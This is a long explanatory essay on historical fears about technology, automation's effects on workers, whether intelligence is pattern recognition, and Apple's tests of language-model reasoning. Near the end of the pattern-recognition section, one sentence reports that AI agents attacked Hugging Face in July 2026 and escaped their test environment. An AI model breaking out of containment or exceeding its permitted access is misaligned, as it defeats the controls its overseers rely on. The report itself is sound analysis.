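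Programmers who did the Y2K repairs tend to credit their work for how little went wrong, and they had found plenty of real faults. One that went uncorrected caused a computer at a Sheffield laboratory to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were given the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics point to Italy, Russia and many small businesses, which had done much less and hardly suffered more. The same sort of evidence settles the swine flu case, but it is weaker here because unprepared countries often depended less on computers, and they used software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. With swine flu, vaccinating people in one country would not have made the virus harmless in another.

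Both sides are probably partly right. The bug would have caused many expensive failures if nobody had fixed it in advance, so that work prevented some harm. But the warning that civilised life would collapse was probably false, because people could have repaired most failures within days, as they did in the places that waited.

### Fears of catastrophe

In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, and soon realised that if a neutron could split an atom in a way that released two more neutrons, each of those could do the same, and the reaction would multiply. He had no idea which element would behave like this, but he patented the idea and had the British Admiralty keep it secret because he could see that it might lead to a bomb. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin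 split uranium, and less than seven years later two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Szilard's warning was correct and Rutherford's reassurance was wrong, although Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 used far more energy than they released. The bombings don't show whether the later fear that nuclear war will end civilisation is correct.

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American bomb, asked whether its heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere alight. His colleague Hans Bethe quickly found reasons to think it impossible. A later report by Teller and two others concluded that the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusing nitrogen could supply it, so the gas would cool before the reaction could spread. Hundreds of bombs have since exploded in the atmosphere without igniting it, which refutes the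 fear. The question was still worth asking, and the physicists could answer it only because they understood the reactions fairly well. Even their report recommended further work. Another weapons calculation did prove wrong in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

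Biologists had a similar worry in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to suspend the riskiest work. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for the more dangerous ones and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The American government issued similar rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, after tests suggested that the fear was exaggerated.

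No known epidemic has come from this research. That is fairly strong evidence against the specific fear about cancer, since laboratories around the world have kept moving genes between species under much looser rules. It neither confirms nor refutes the broader warning that people might engineer a dangerous microbe, because the most dangerous experiments were restricted or never done, and the Asilomar meeting deliberately left biological weapons off its agenda.

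The "grey goo" warning has never been tested. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build copies of themselves. Starting from one machine, if each made a copy every 1,000 seconds, there would be over 68 billion after ten hours, and they might consume all living things for raw material. In 2004 Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need free-ranging machines that copy themselves, and that such an accident was therefore unlikely. Nobody has built such a machine, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show whether the warning was right. The case does show that a vivid danger can get a lot of attention decades before anyone knows whether the machine is possible.

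Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) made a testable prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed millions rather than hundreds of millions. World population has more than doubled since the book came out, while food production per person has risen. Ehrlich's prediction was false even if, as his defenders can argue, new varieties of wheat and rice, together with family planning, prevented the disaster. It would count as an averted harm if he had warned of what would happen unless people acted, but he wrote that the deaths would come whatever emergency programmes anyone began.

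Fear of overpopulation also did harm. Ehrlich and many others had argued for compulsion if voluntary methods failed. In 1976 and 1977, during a state of emergency, the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of them poor men whom officials had threatened with the loss of their wages, homes or rations.

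## What happened when machines were feared to destroy jobs

Machines have taken over people's trades many times, and censuses and wage records show roughly what happened to the workers. The most famous protesters were the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816 and signed their threats with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. "Luddite" is now an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology, though most Luddites did not oppose new technology in general.

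*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) explains that the Luddites wanted different things in different places. The stocking makers of Nottinghamshire, who started the riots, used machines themselves and cared more about low pay and bad working practices. In Lancashire, the machines were a convenient target in a quarrel between workers and employers. Only the croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, clearly set out to stop machines from doing their work.

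Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The machines continued to spread. In 1817, Yorkshire's croppers counted 3,378 men in their trade, of whom 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only some. Factories displaced far more of the weavers who worked at home on handlooms. Britain's cotton trade had roughly 240,000 of these weavers in 1830 and about 10,000 by 1860. Mokyr and colleagues describe this as mostly a one-generation problem because the weavers' children could find other work, though for the weavers themselves it lasted most of a working life.

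### Engels' pause

Workers who kept their jobs may not have gained much for a long time either. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Allen named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, which closed most of the gap.

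Allen thinks the new technology itself caused the pause. It made capital such as mills and machines more valuable, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners saved and invested part of these profits, and wages began to keep up with output once the country had built enough of the new equipment.

Historians disagree about the wage figures because they have to reconstruct both what people earned and what they paid for food, rent and clothes. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reviews the rival estimates for 1780 to 1840. Allen's 12% comes from an index by Charles Feinstein, and using Allen's own measure of living costs would raise it to 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%, which would mean there was no pause. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds Clark's series convincing, but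 Crafts recalculates the growth of output per worker as 39%, which narrows the gap between output growth and wage growth.

Crafts also points out that a wage could buy only slightly more for the worker and still take as large a share of what the employer earned, because factory goods such as cotton cloth were quickly getting cheaper. He estimates that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44%. Profits' share grew mainly because the share going to landlords' rents shrank. Crafts thinks wages rose slowly mostly because productivity did. If he is right, the period is a poor precedent for the fear that AI will enrich its owners at workers' expense.

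Even Clark's estimate implies growth of only about 0.6% a year, and Feinstein's implies 0.2%. The Industrial Revolution made workers better off, but on most of these estimates someone who started work in 1780 would have noticed little improvement.

### Predictions of mass unemployment

Some economists feared for jobs as well as wages. David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he warned that it could make part of the population "redundant". Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence that machines caused large-scale unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, and by the late 19th century most economists had lost interest in the question.

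The fear returned in the Great Depression. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later headed the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, expected machines to go on displacing workers faster than other employers could hire them. About a fifth of American workers were then unemployed. By 1944 fewer than 2% were, although industry had more machinery than ever. The main cause of the Depression's unemployment was therefore probably a lack of spending.

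In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader who said that within thirty years, as little as 2% of the world's labour force might be enough to produce everything people demanded. Thirty years later, in 2025, unemployment in rich countries was around 5%.

Mokyr and colleagues argue that these predictions failed partly because early machines replaced strength and dexterity in only a limited number of tasks, and factories still needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created jobs that nobody had foreseen, such as telegraph operator.

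Machines did reduce the hours each person worked. In the industrial countries of the West, the average employee worked about 2,950 hours a year in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998, so people took part of the gain as free time. John Maynard Keynes expected a much larger drop, and in 1930 he imagined his grandchildren's generation working fifteen hours a week. Skidelsky (2023), in *The Machine Age*, finds that incomes in rich countries have since risen about fivefold, much as Keynes expected, but the full-time week has fallen only from about 50 hours to 40. One of his explanations is that people kept wanting more things, which also helps explain why so much work remained.

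### The telephone operators

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed American telephone operators replaced by dial telephones, whose individual outcomes can't be seen in national totals. In 1920, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, until dial telephones let callers connect calls themselves. AT&T introduced dialling one city at a time, partly for reasons that had little to do with the local economy. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and the similar town of Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

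This let Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities that had changed over with cities that hadn't. Their main sample had 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, and 261 of those cities changed over by 1940. Many women changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace individuals from one census to the next. They then compared operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

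After a city changed over, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators and over 25 at the time were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all than they would otherwise have been. Among former operators of all ages who still worked, the change raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 operators had found new jobs a year after losing theirs, 18 of them back at the telephone company, but many had spent time unemployed and were earning less.

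Girls who came of age after the change did better. They were about as likely to have a job as girls before them, mostly because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross found that much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers invented new uses for the newly available workers. They conclude in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that fears for young people entering the labour market were misplaced.

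The result for these later cohorts is a little uncertain. The change eliminated operator jobs held by about 0.7% of all young women in these cities. The best estimate of its effect on their overall employment is close to zero, but the margin of error includes a loss of that size. The recovery was also weaker during the Depression and in manufacturing cities, so it seems to have depended on other employers wanting to hire.

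### Cash machines and bank tellers

In 2011 President Barack Obama cited cash machines as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) responded with figures from the economist James Bessen showing that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread. CCIA, an association of technology companies, gives Bessen's totals as around 500,000 tellers in the 1980s and nearly 600,000 by 2010.

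Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, from about 20 to 13 in the average city market by Bessen's estimate. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent more time selling loans and other services. The machines thus took over part of the tellers' job without reducing the number of tellers. But total American employment grew by about 40% between 1980 and 2010, so tellers still became a smaller share of the workforce.

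Fortune (2026) applied the example to AI, saying that cash machines had been much less of a threat to a mid-career teller in the 1980s than people assumed. That seems right, but teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects that number to fall another 13% by 2035.

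Online and mobile banking seem to be the main reason teller numbers fell. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but phone apps give customers less reason to visit them. The decline was hard to predict. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counted 472,000 tellers in 2018 and presented them as proof that the job had survived even the smartphone. An earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast expected a 12% fall over the ten years from 2018. If the counts are comparable, the number had fallen by 28% after seven. Bankers could learn very little about the effects of the next technology from thirty years of reassuring data on cash machines.

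### The evidence on AI so far

In these cases, people who feared the machines were wrong about total employment in the long run but often right about the workers who were displaced. Saying that technology has always created more jobs than it destroyed therefore doesn't do much to answer a worker who asks whether AI will take her job. Even if the claim is true, she may lose her job, and the new ones may go to someone younger in another city.

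The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing people comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. Their first paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), used the payroll records of millions of American workers. The title refers to young workers, who might show the effects of AI before anyone else. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first paper found that employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. To explain the difference, the researchers suggested that AI can replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn from experience.

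This is nearly the reverse of what happened to telephone operators, among whom experienced women were hurt most. But the two studies measure different things. The Stanford figure covers particular jobs, so it should be compared with the 50% to 80% fall in young operators, during which young women's overall employment stayed about the same. The 19% alone doesn't show whether the missing young programmers are unemployed or doing something else.

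Other researchers have found little evidence of disruption. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours up to 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the mix of occupations across the American economy in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Sceptics of the Stanford result add that vacancies for programmers began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose and technology companies ended their rapid pandemic hiring. The Stanford team tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm.

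These findings conflict less than they appear to. A fall in hiring among 22-year-olds in a few occupations would barely change the figures for a whole economy, and the title of the Stanford update says that displacement is not widespread. The Danish data also end before AI agents could do long pieces of work by themselves. The most reasonable reading is that AI has probably reduced openings for some young people and hasn't yet reduced employment overall. We would expect the same pattern in the early years of either a familiar transition or a much worse one.

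### If machines could do the new jobs too

Displaced workers found new jobs in the past because there were always things that machines couldn't do. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* describes the worry that this is ending. Earlier machines replaced physical work and left people to do the thinking, but machines now replace mental work too. If an AI system could learn most new tasks as soon as they appeared, and do them as well as a person for less money, new tasks would no longer create many jobs. People who argue this way often compare workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, and no new industry employed the rest.

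Whether AI differs in kind from earlier machines is a separate dispute. In 2015, Mokyr and colleagues already called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different for large parts of the labour market. But they thought lasting mass unemployment highly unlikely, partly because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that it makes sense to give someone the work they are least bad at, even if someone else is better at everything.

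Suppose an AI system can design ten advertisements or check twenty invoices in an hour, while a person can design one advertisement or check ten invoices. The system is better at both, but it gives up five advertisements to check ten invoices, while the person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense for the person to check invoices.

The principle guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that they can live on the pay. If a company can run another copy of the system for a dollar an hour, that copy will check twenty invoices for the dollar, so the person's ten are worth only 50 cents. The economics writer Noah Smith replies that computing power will stay scarce. If there are always more valuable uses for it than checking invoices, running another copy will cost much more than a dollar, and people can keep well-paid work. This could well be true for a long time, but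 it depends on computing staying expensive compared with what a person needs to live.

Economists who model automation's effect on workers get different answers depending on their assumptions. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) find that wages can keep rising if some tasks always remain too complex for machines, but eventually collapse if machines can do everything. In their model, wages may rise for years before the collapse, so we couldn't tell from rising wages which case we are in.

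People have some protection that horses lacked. They can vote, own shares in the companies that use the machines, and prefer to buy certain services from other people. Mokyr and colleagues expected that governments might need to top up some workers' wages and provide more food, housing, education and health care. The handloom weavers had very little such help, and most of them couldn't vote.

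## Whether intelligence is pattern recognition

Borella called AI a sophisticated autocomplete engine, placing it among the tools that people once feared and now use without a thought. Ray Kurzweil describes the human brain in a rather similar way. If he is right, the description can't show that AI is limited. It also doesn't group AI with the earlier tools, since bicycles and telegraphs don't recognise patterns.

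People who say that intelligence is pattern recognition may be making any of three claims:

- *Part*: recognising patterns is one of the things an intelligent mind does.
- *Enough*: a system that recognised patterns well enough would be intelligent, whatever else it lacked.
- *All*: intelligence consists of nothing else, so reasoning and planning are pattern recognition too.

Hardly anyone denies that pattern recognition is part of intelligence. If it is all of intelligence, then it is also enough to produce intelligence. But it could be enough even if human thought involves something more. A machine might manage without the rest, just as airliners fly without flapping their wings as birds do. People who dismiss AI because it only matches patterns are assuming that pattern recognition isn't enough, yet many of the best-known objections argue instead that it isn't all of intelligence.

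### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players, and perhaps fewer, but the moves they consider are better. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They took positions from published games between good players, and made others by scattering the same pieces at random. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. On positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master's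 advantage vanished, so the master didn't have a better memory in general.

Chase and Simon also found that the players placed pieces in quick bursts, separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Pieces in the same burst tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a colour or type, whereas pieces on either side of a pause were related little more than they would be by chance. Chase and Simon inferred that players remember the board in *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces that they store as single items. Of 77 chunks that the master recalled, 60 belonged to three common types, such as a chain of pawns or the usual defensive arrangement around a castled king.

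They concluded that the master had an ordinary short-term memory and a store of patterns built up over years of practice. They thought a "modest vocabulary" of patterns might be enough, though the usual estimate is now about 50,000. Slow, conscious deduction had become fast, unconscious perception, so masters are fairly accurate when they claim to "see" the right move.

The sample was only three players, and the master recalled more chunks than the others as well as larger ones, although the theory predicted that everyone would hold about the same number. Later work has mostly supported the theory. When Fernand Gobet and Simon combined many experiments in 1996, they found that experts have a slight advantage even on random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains that a few small, meaningful groups of pieces still form by chance, and experts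 apparently notice them.

But remembering a board is different from playing well. The psychologist Dennis Holding criticised the theory and put more weight on search, which means working through possible moves and the opponent's replies. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* argues in response that Holding's theory lacks mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. Nobody can examine every move, so a player needs some way to choose which ones to examine. On this account, a master uses both recognition and search. This strongly supports the claim that pattern recognition is part of intelligence, but it supports the claim that pattern recognition is all of intelligence only if search is also a kind of recognition.

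### Kurzweil and Hofstadter

Kurzweil's theory is about the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up about 80% of the human brain. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm. He says it consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, and that each module learns to recognise a pattern.

The modules form a hierarchy. In a review excerpted in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, the philosopher Colin McGinn illustrates it with the letter A. Low-level recognisers respond to a horizontal bar and two sloping lines, a higher one combines these into an A, and a still higher one combines letters into the word APPLE. Information also flows downwards. After "APPL", the recogniser for E responds to less evidence than usual, which helps explain how people can read smudged print or recognise a face in shadow.

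Kurzweil thinks the last big enlargement of the neocortex made language, art and science possible, so more of the same thing produced a new kind of ability. He concludes that adding more recognisers, to a brain or a machine, should do so again. That is the "enough" claim, and his theory also comes close to the "all" claim.

Even if the neocortex is as uniform as Kurzweil says, its parts could do different jobs, just as a computer runs a spreadsheet and a flight simulator on the same kind of circuit. Recognition also seems to need something to recognise, but a person planning next summer's holiday has no holiday in front of them. Kurzweil could answer that pattern recognisers trigger one another without input from the senses. That may be true, but they would then be doing more than the word "recognise" suggests.

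Edward Feser, quoted in The New Atlantis, objects that Kurzweil's pattern recognisers have only limited generality, whereas concepts are truly universal. A stored image of a triangle resembles some triangles more than others, while the concept applies to all of them exactly. A letter to The New York Review of Books objects more simply that brains and computers may both recognise patterns but do it differently. That weakens any inference from how the brain works to what a machine will do, though the machine's method could be better or worse than the brain's.

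The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has a broader idea of what a pattern is. In an essay in *Presidential Lectures*, he writes that "analogy is everything, or very nearly so". He sees each concept as a bundle of analogies and thinking as a series of leaps from one bundle to the next.

His best example is the word "shadow". The dry land behind a mountain range lies in a rain shadow, and after a snowfall the green patch under a tree could be called a snow shadow. A young swimmer can be in the shadow of her mother, an Olympic competitor. Decades after a war, a population has a kind of shadow where the children the dead would have had are missing. These cases look nothing alike, but in most of them something blocked a flow, and English speakers understand the word each time without effort. Similarly, someone who reads a report of one group driving another from its land may think "ethnic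 cleansing", though the report never uses the phrase. The same phrase could come to mind if they heard the report or read it in Braille.

In *A Review of Mental Leaps*, Hofstadter calls the ability to see the core of a matter the key to analogy and to all intelligence, so he doesn't mean matching by appearance. This makes his view more plausible than a theory about letters and lines. But even if all thinking is analogy, the hardest part is still unexplained, which is what separates good analogies from bad ones. The comparison of AI with coffee is an analogy, and so was Benjamin Franklin's comparison of lightning with electricity in a laboratory. Hofstadter acknowledges that the view may be too broad.

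### The objection from language

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized *connectionism*, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken as it learns. Today's large language models are networks of this general kind, though far bigger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist who memorises phrases from a book can learn any one of them without the others, and might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the native speaker's ability *systematic*, and explain it by saying that sentences have parts, and that a person who knows the parts and the rules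 for combining them can produce and understand all the combinations.

They then extend the argument to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Thoughts must therefore have parts too, and the mind must process thoughts according to how those parts fit together. This is the "language of thought". Nothing would make a network systematic if it only linked one whole pattern to another.

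Researchers responded to the challenge by building networks meant to show systematic behaviour, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found that it was generally unclear whether these models met it. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, explains why the challenge is hard to escape. A network that can't explain systematic thought is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought isn't a rival to the language-of-thought theory.

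That is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants an alternative theory, but much less of one for an engineer, who can use the network whichever theory explains it. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can in principle carry out structured operations, so their argument doesn't show that a network trained on patterns will stay limited to what it has memorized, like a speaker who has only a phrase book.

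### The objection from causes

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is *association*, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which a shop's records may show. The next is *intervention*, or what will happen if someone acts, for example by doubling the price of toothpaste. The highest is *counterfactuals*, or what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald hadn't shot him. Nobody can answer a question at one level with information only from the levels below.

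Suppose 200 people have an illness, half of them mildly, and doctors give a useless drug mostly to the mild cases.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it | Recovered, drug or no drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 80 | 20 | 90% |
| Severe illness | 20 | 80 | 40% |

Of the 100 people who took the drug, 80 recovered, compared with 50 of the 100 who didn't. A program that learned this pattern would correctly predict that someone who had taken the drug was more likely to recover. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, 65% would recover, the same as if they gave it to no one. In Pearl's notation, P(recover | drug) is 80%, and P(recover | *do*(drug)) is 65%. Calculating the second number requires knowing that severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, which the records alone can't establish, however many patients they cover.

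*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) equates the lowest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy with pattern recognition. If that is right, the claim that intelligence is all pattern recognition is false, because people routinely ask and answer questions at the higher levels. Pearl thinks this ability explains our success as a species. Evolution took millions of years to give eagles superb eyes, but people built eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand years because they could imagine an alternative and ask what would happen.

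Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. But his argument is about what passive data can show, and some programs don't learn passively. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts ordinary learning from examples on the first level and multi-armed bandits (programs that try out options and learn from the results) on the second. An AI agent that changes a line of code and runs the program again is also intervening. Even a model trained only on text has access to many reports of people's experiments. Humans can't infer causes from observations without assumptions either. Pearl's argument doesn't show that AI systems can't get what a learner needs to infer causes, although it does identify what that is.

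### The objection from learning

The AI researcher François Chollet criticises his field for measuring skill instead of the ability to learn. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Skill at chess suggests that a person can learn other things, because nobody is born knowing the game, but it doesn't suggest the same about a program. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.

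His definition has four other terms. The *scope* is the range of tasks considered. *Priors* are what the system knows when it starts, and *experience* is what it meets while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has seen. As *ARCLE* (2024) explains, a system scores higher if it copes with harder generalisation, and lower if it needed more prior knowledge or experience to do so. Roughly, the formula divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, then averages the result over the tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2,000, the first counts as more intelligent.

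By this definition, the chess master's store of patterns is a skill, and intelligence is whatever allowed the master to acquire it. A large collection of patterns is therefore poor evidence of intelligence on its own. But Chollet's definition doesn't depend on how a system learns. He would have to call a program intelligent if it picked up new skills quickly by recognising patterns, so he is arguing against memorisation more than against pattern recognition.

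These terms are harder to measure than to define. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sceptical dialogue about Chollet's proposal, the writer says they have never heard of anyone measuring generalisation. Chollet's own attempt is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that AI models can solve nearly all of the first version, though this doesn't show whether they solve the puzzles in the way he intended.

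### Counting ones

Checking whether a string of 20 binary digits contains an odd number of ones shows the difference between storing examples and having a method. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such strings, so a program that stores the answers for 10,000 of them covers about 1%.

The program can't reliably answer the remaining 99% by copying the answer from the most similar string it knows. Changing any one digit adds or removes a one, which reverses the answer, so all 20 of a string's closest neighbours have the wrong answer. A known string has the right answer only if it differs by an even number of digits, and working out whether that number is even is the original problem again.

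A very short procedure can determine whether any string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. It starts in the state "even" and reads the digits in order, switching states at each 1 and keeping the same state at each 0. The final state is the answer. For 1011, the states after each digit are odd, odd, even and odd, which is right because there are three 1s. The same procedure works on a string of a million digits without any stored examples.

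Fodor and Pylyshyn make this point when they dismiss the trick of storing all the pairs that define a function. Learning from examples may still work, because some networks can carry a state from one digit to the next, and training might lead such a network to the two-state procedure. The task the developers trained the program to do also matters little. "Autocomplete" describes a task, and a program could complete "17 times 23 is" by remembering the sentence or by multiplying.

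### What "pattern" has to mean

The "all" claim is nearly trivial if any procedure that a system can learn counts as a pattern. Someone who holds the claim could then call the two-state procedure an abstract pattern, but long division and chess search would count too, and it is hard to think of anything intelligent that wouldn't. We would learn very little about brains or machines from such a claim.

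If a pattern means a surface likeness to earlier examples, the claim that intelligence is pattern recognition is definite and false. A ten-year-old who can count solves the problem of the ones for strings unlike any they have seen, even though relying on likeness would mislead them. People also understand new sentences and ask what would happen if they acted differently. Much of the dispute persists because people defend the claim in its broad sense and then draw conclusions from the narrow one. "AI only matches patterns" is believable if "patterns" covers everything a network could learn, but the word "only" makes sense just with the narrow meaning.

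A more useful question, between these two readings, is how far a system's performance depends on familiarity. Chase and Simon tested this with random chess boards, and the master's skill mostly disappeared. Someone doing long multiplication, by contrast, should do just as well with numbers they have never seen together. People apparently rely on familiar patterns for some tasks and general procedures for others, and the same may be true of a machine, so researchers have to test each task separately.

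Neither reading settles whether an AI system is dangerous. The hospital tool that missed most cases of sepsis seems to have relied on surface likeness, and that made it unsafe. A computer worm can shut down hospitals without any intelligence, because it only needs to copy itself and find unprotected machines. And if developers can produce skill with enough data, as Chollet says, they can produce skill at breaking into computers or writing fraudulent letters.

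The broad reading doesn't show that AI is dangerous either. If intelligence is pattern recognition in that sense, nothing about pattern recognition stops a machine from becoming as capable as a person. That removes one reason for comfort, but it doesn't show that any particular system has become that capable, or what it would do if it had. A chess program can beat any human, but it only chooses moves, so its owners have no reason to fear it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been worse than people at many things, but they had software tools and a goal, and they found a way out of their test environment. The company's engineers had to deal with the same break-in whether the agents had reasoned their way in or matched patterns.

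## What tests of AI models show about pattern matching and reasoning

Researchers can test how much a language model depends on familiar examples by changing a familiar problem, or making it longer, and checking whether the model still solves it. Two Apple studies that did this, published in October 2024 and June 2025, helped popularise the claim that AI is "just pattern matching". People still cite their conclusions, although the models they tested are now well behind the best ones.

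### School arithmetic with an extra sentence

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The problems are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers, which researchers call *contamination*. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Someone who understands a problem should do about equally well on every version.

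Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best, stayed at 95%. Contamination would explain such falls, but Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the falls aren't statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer.

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63% on problems like this, and o1-preview, the best model tested, scored 77%, down from 96% on the original problems. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem first generally didn't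 restore their scores.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were copying steps they had seen in training, where nearly every number in a school problem has a use. That is plausible, but pupils also learn to expect that a teacher mentions a number for a reason. The study includes no scores for people, so it can't show how much worse the models did than people. Still, some of the mistakes are hard to excuse. When o1-preview was given current prices and asked what a customer should pay now, it took off 10% because the problem mentioned that prices had been lower last year.

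The same study also lengthened the problems by adding two clauses that affected the answer, and critics of AI cite these results less often. The small model Phi-3.5-mini fell from 82% to 45%, but o1-preview scored 94%, about the same as before. So the best model of 2024 had already largely overcome one of the weaknesses the study found.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The later Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested *reasoning models*, language models that developers train to write out their working at length before they answer. It used four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised a step at a time, and a program checked every move.

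The best known of these is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, then moves the nine on top of it. Moving nine discs takes 511 moves by the same method, so ten take 511 + 1 + 511 = 1,023. In general, *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The method can be written in a few lines, but carrying it out is long and tedious.

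Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was nearly perfect with five discs. The models began to fail at around eight discs, and their accuracy fell to almost nothing with a few more. Near this point, the models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Supplying the method in the prompt didn't help.

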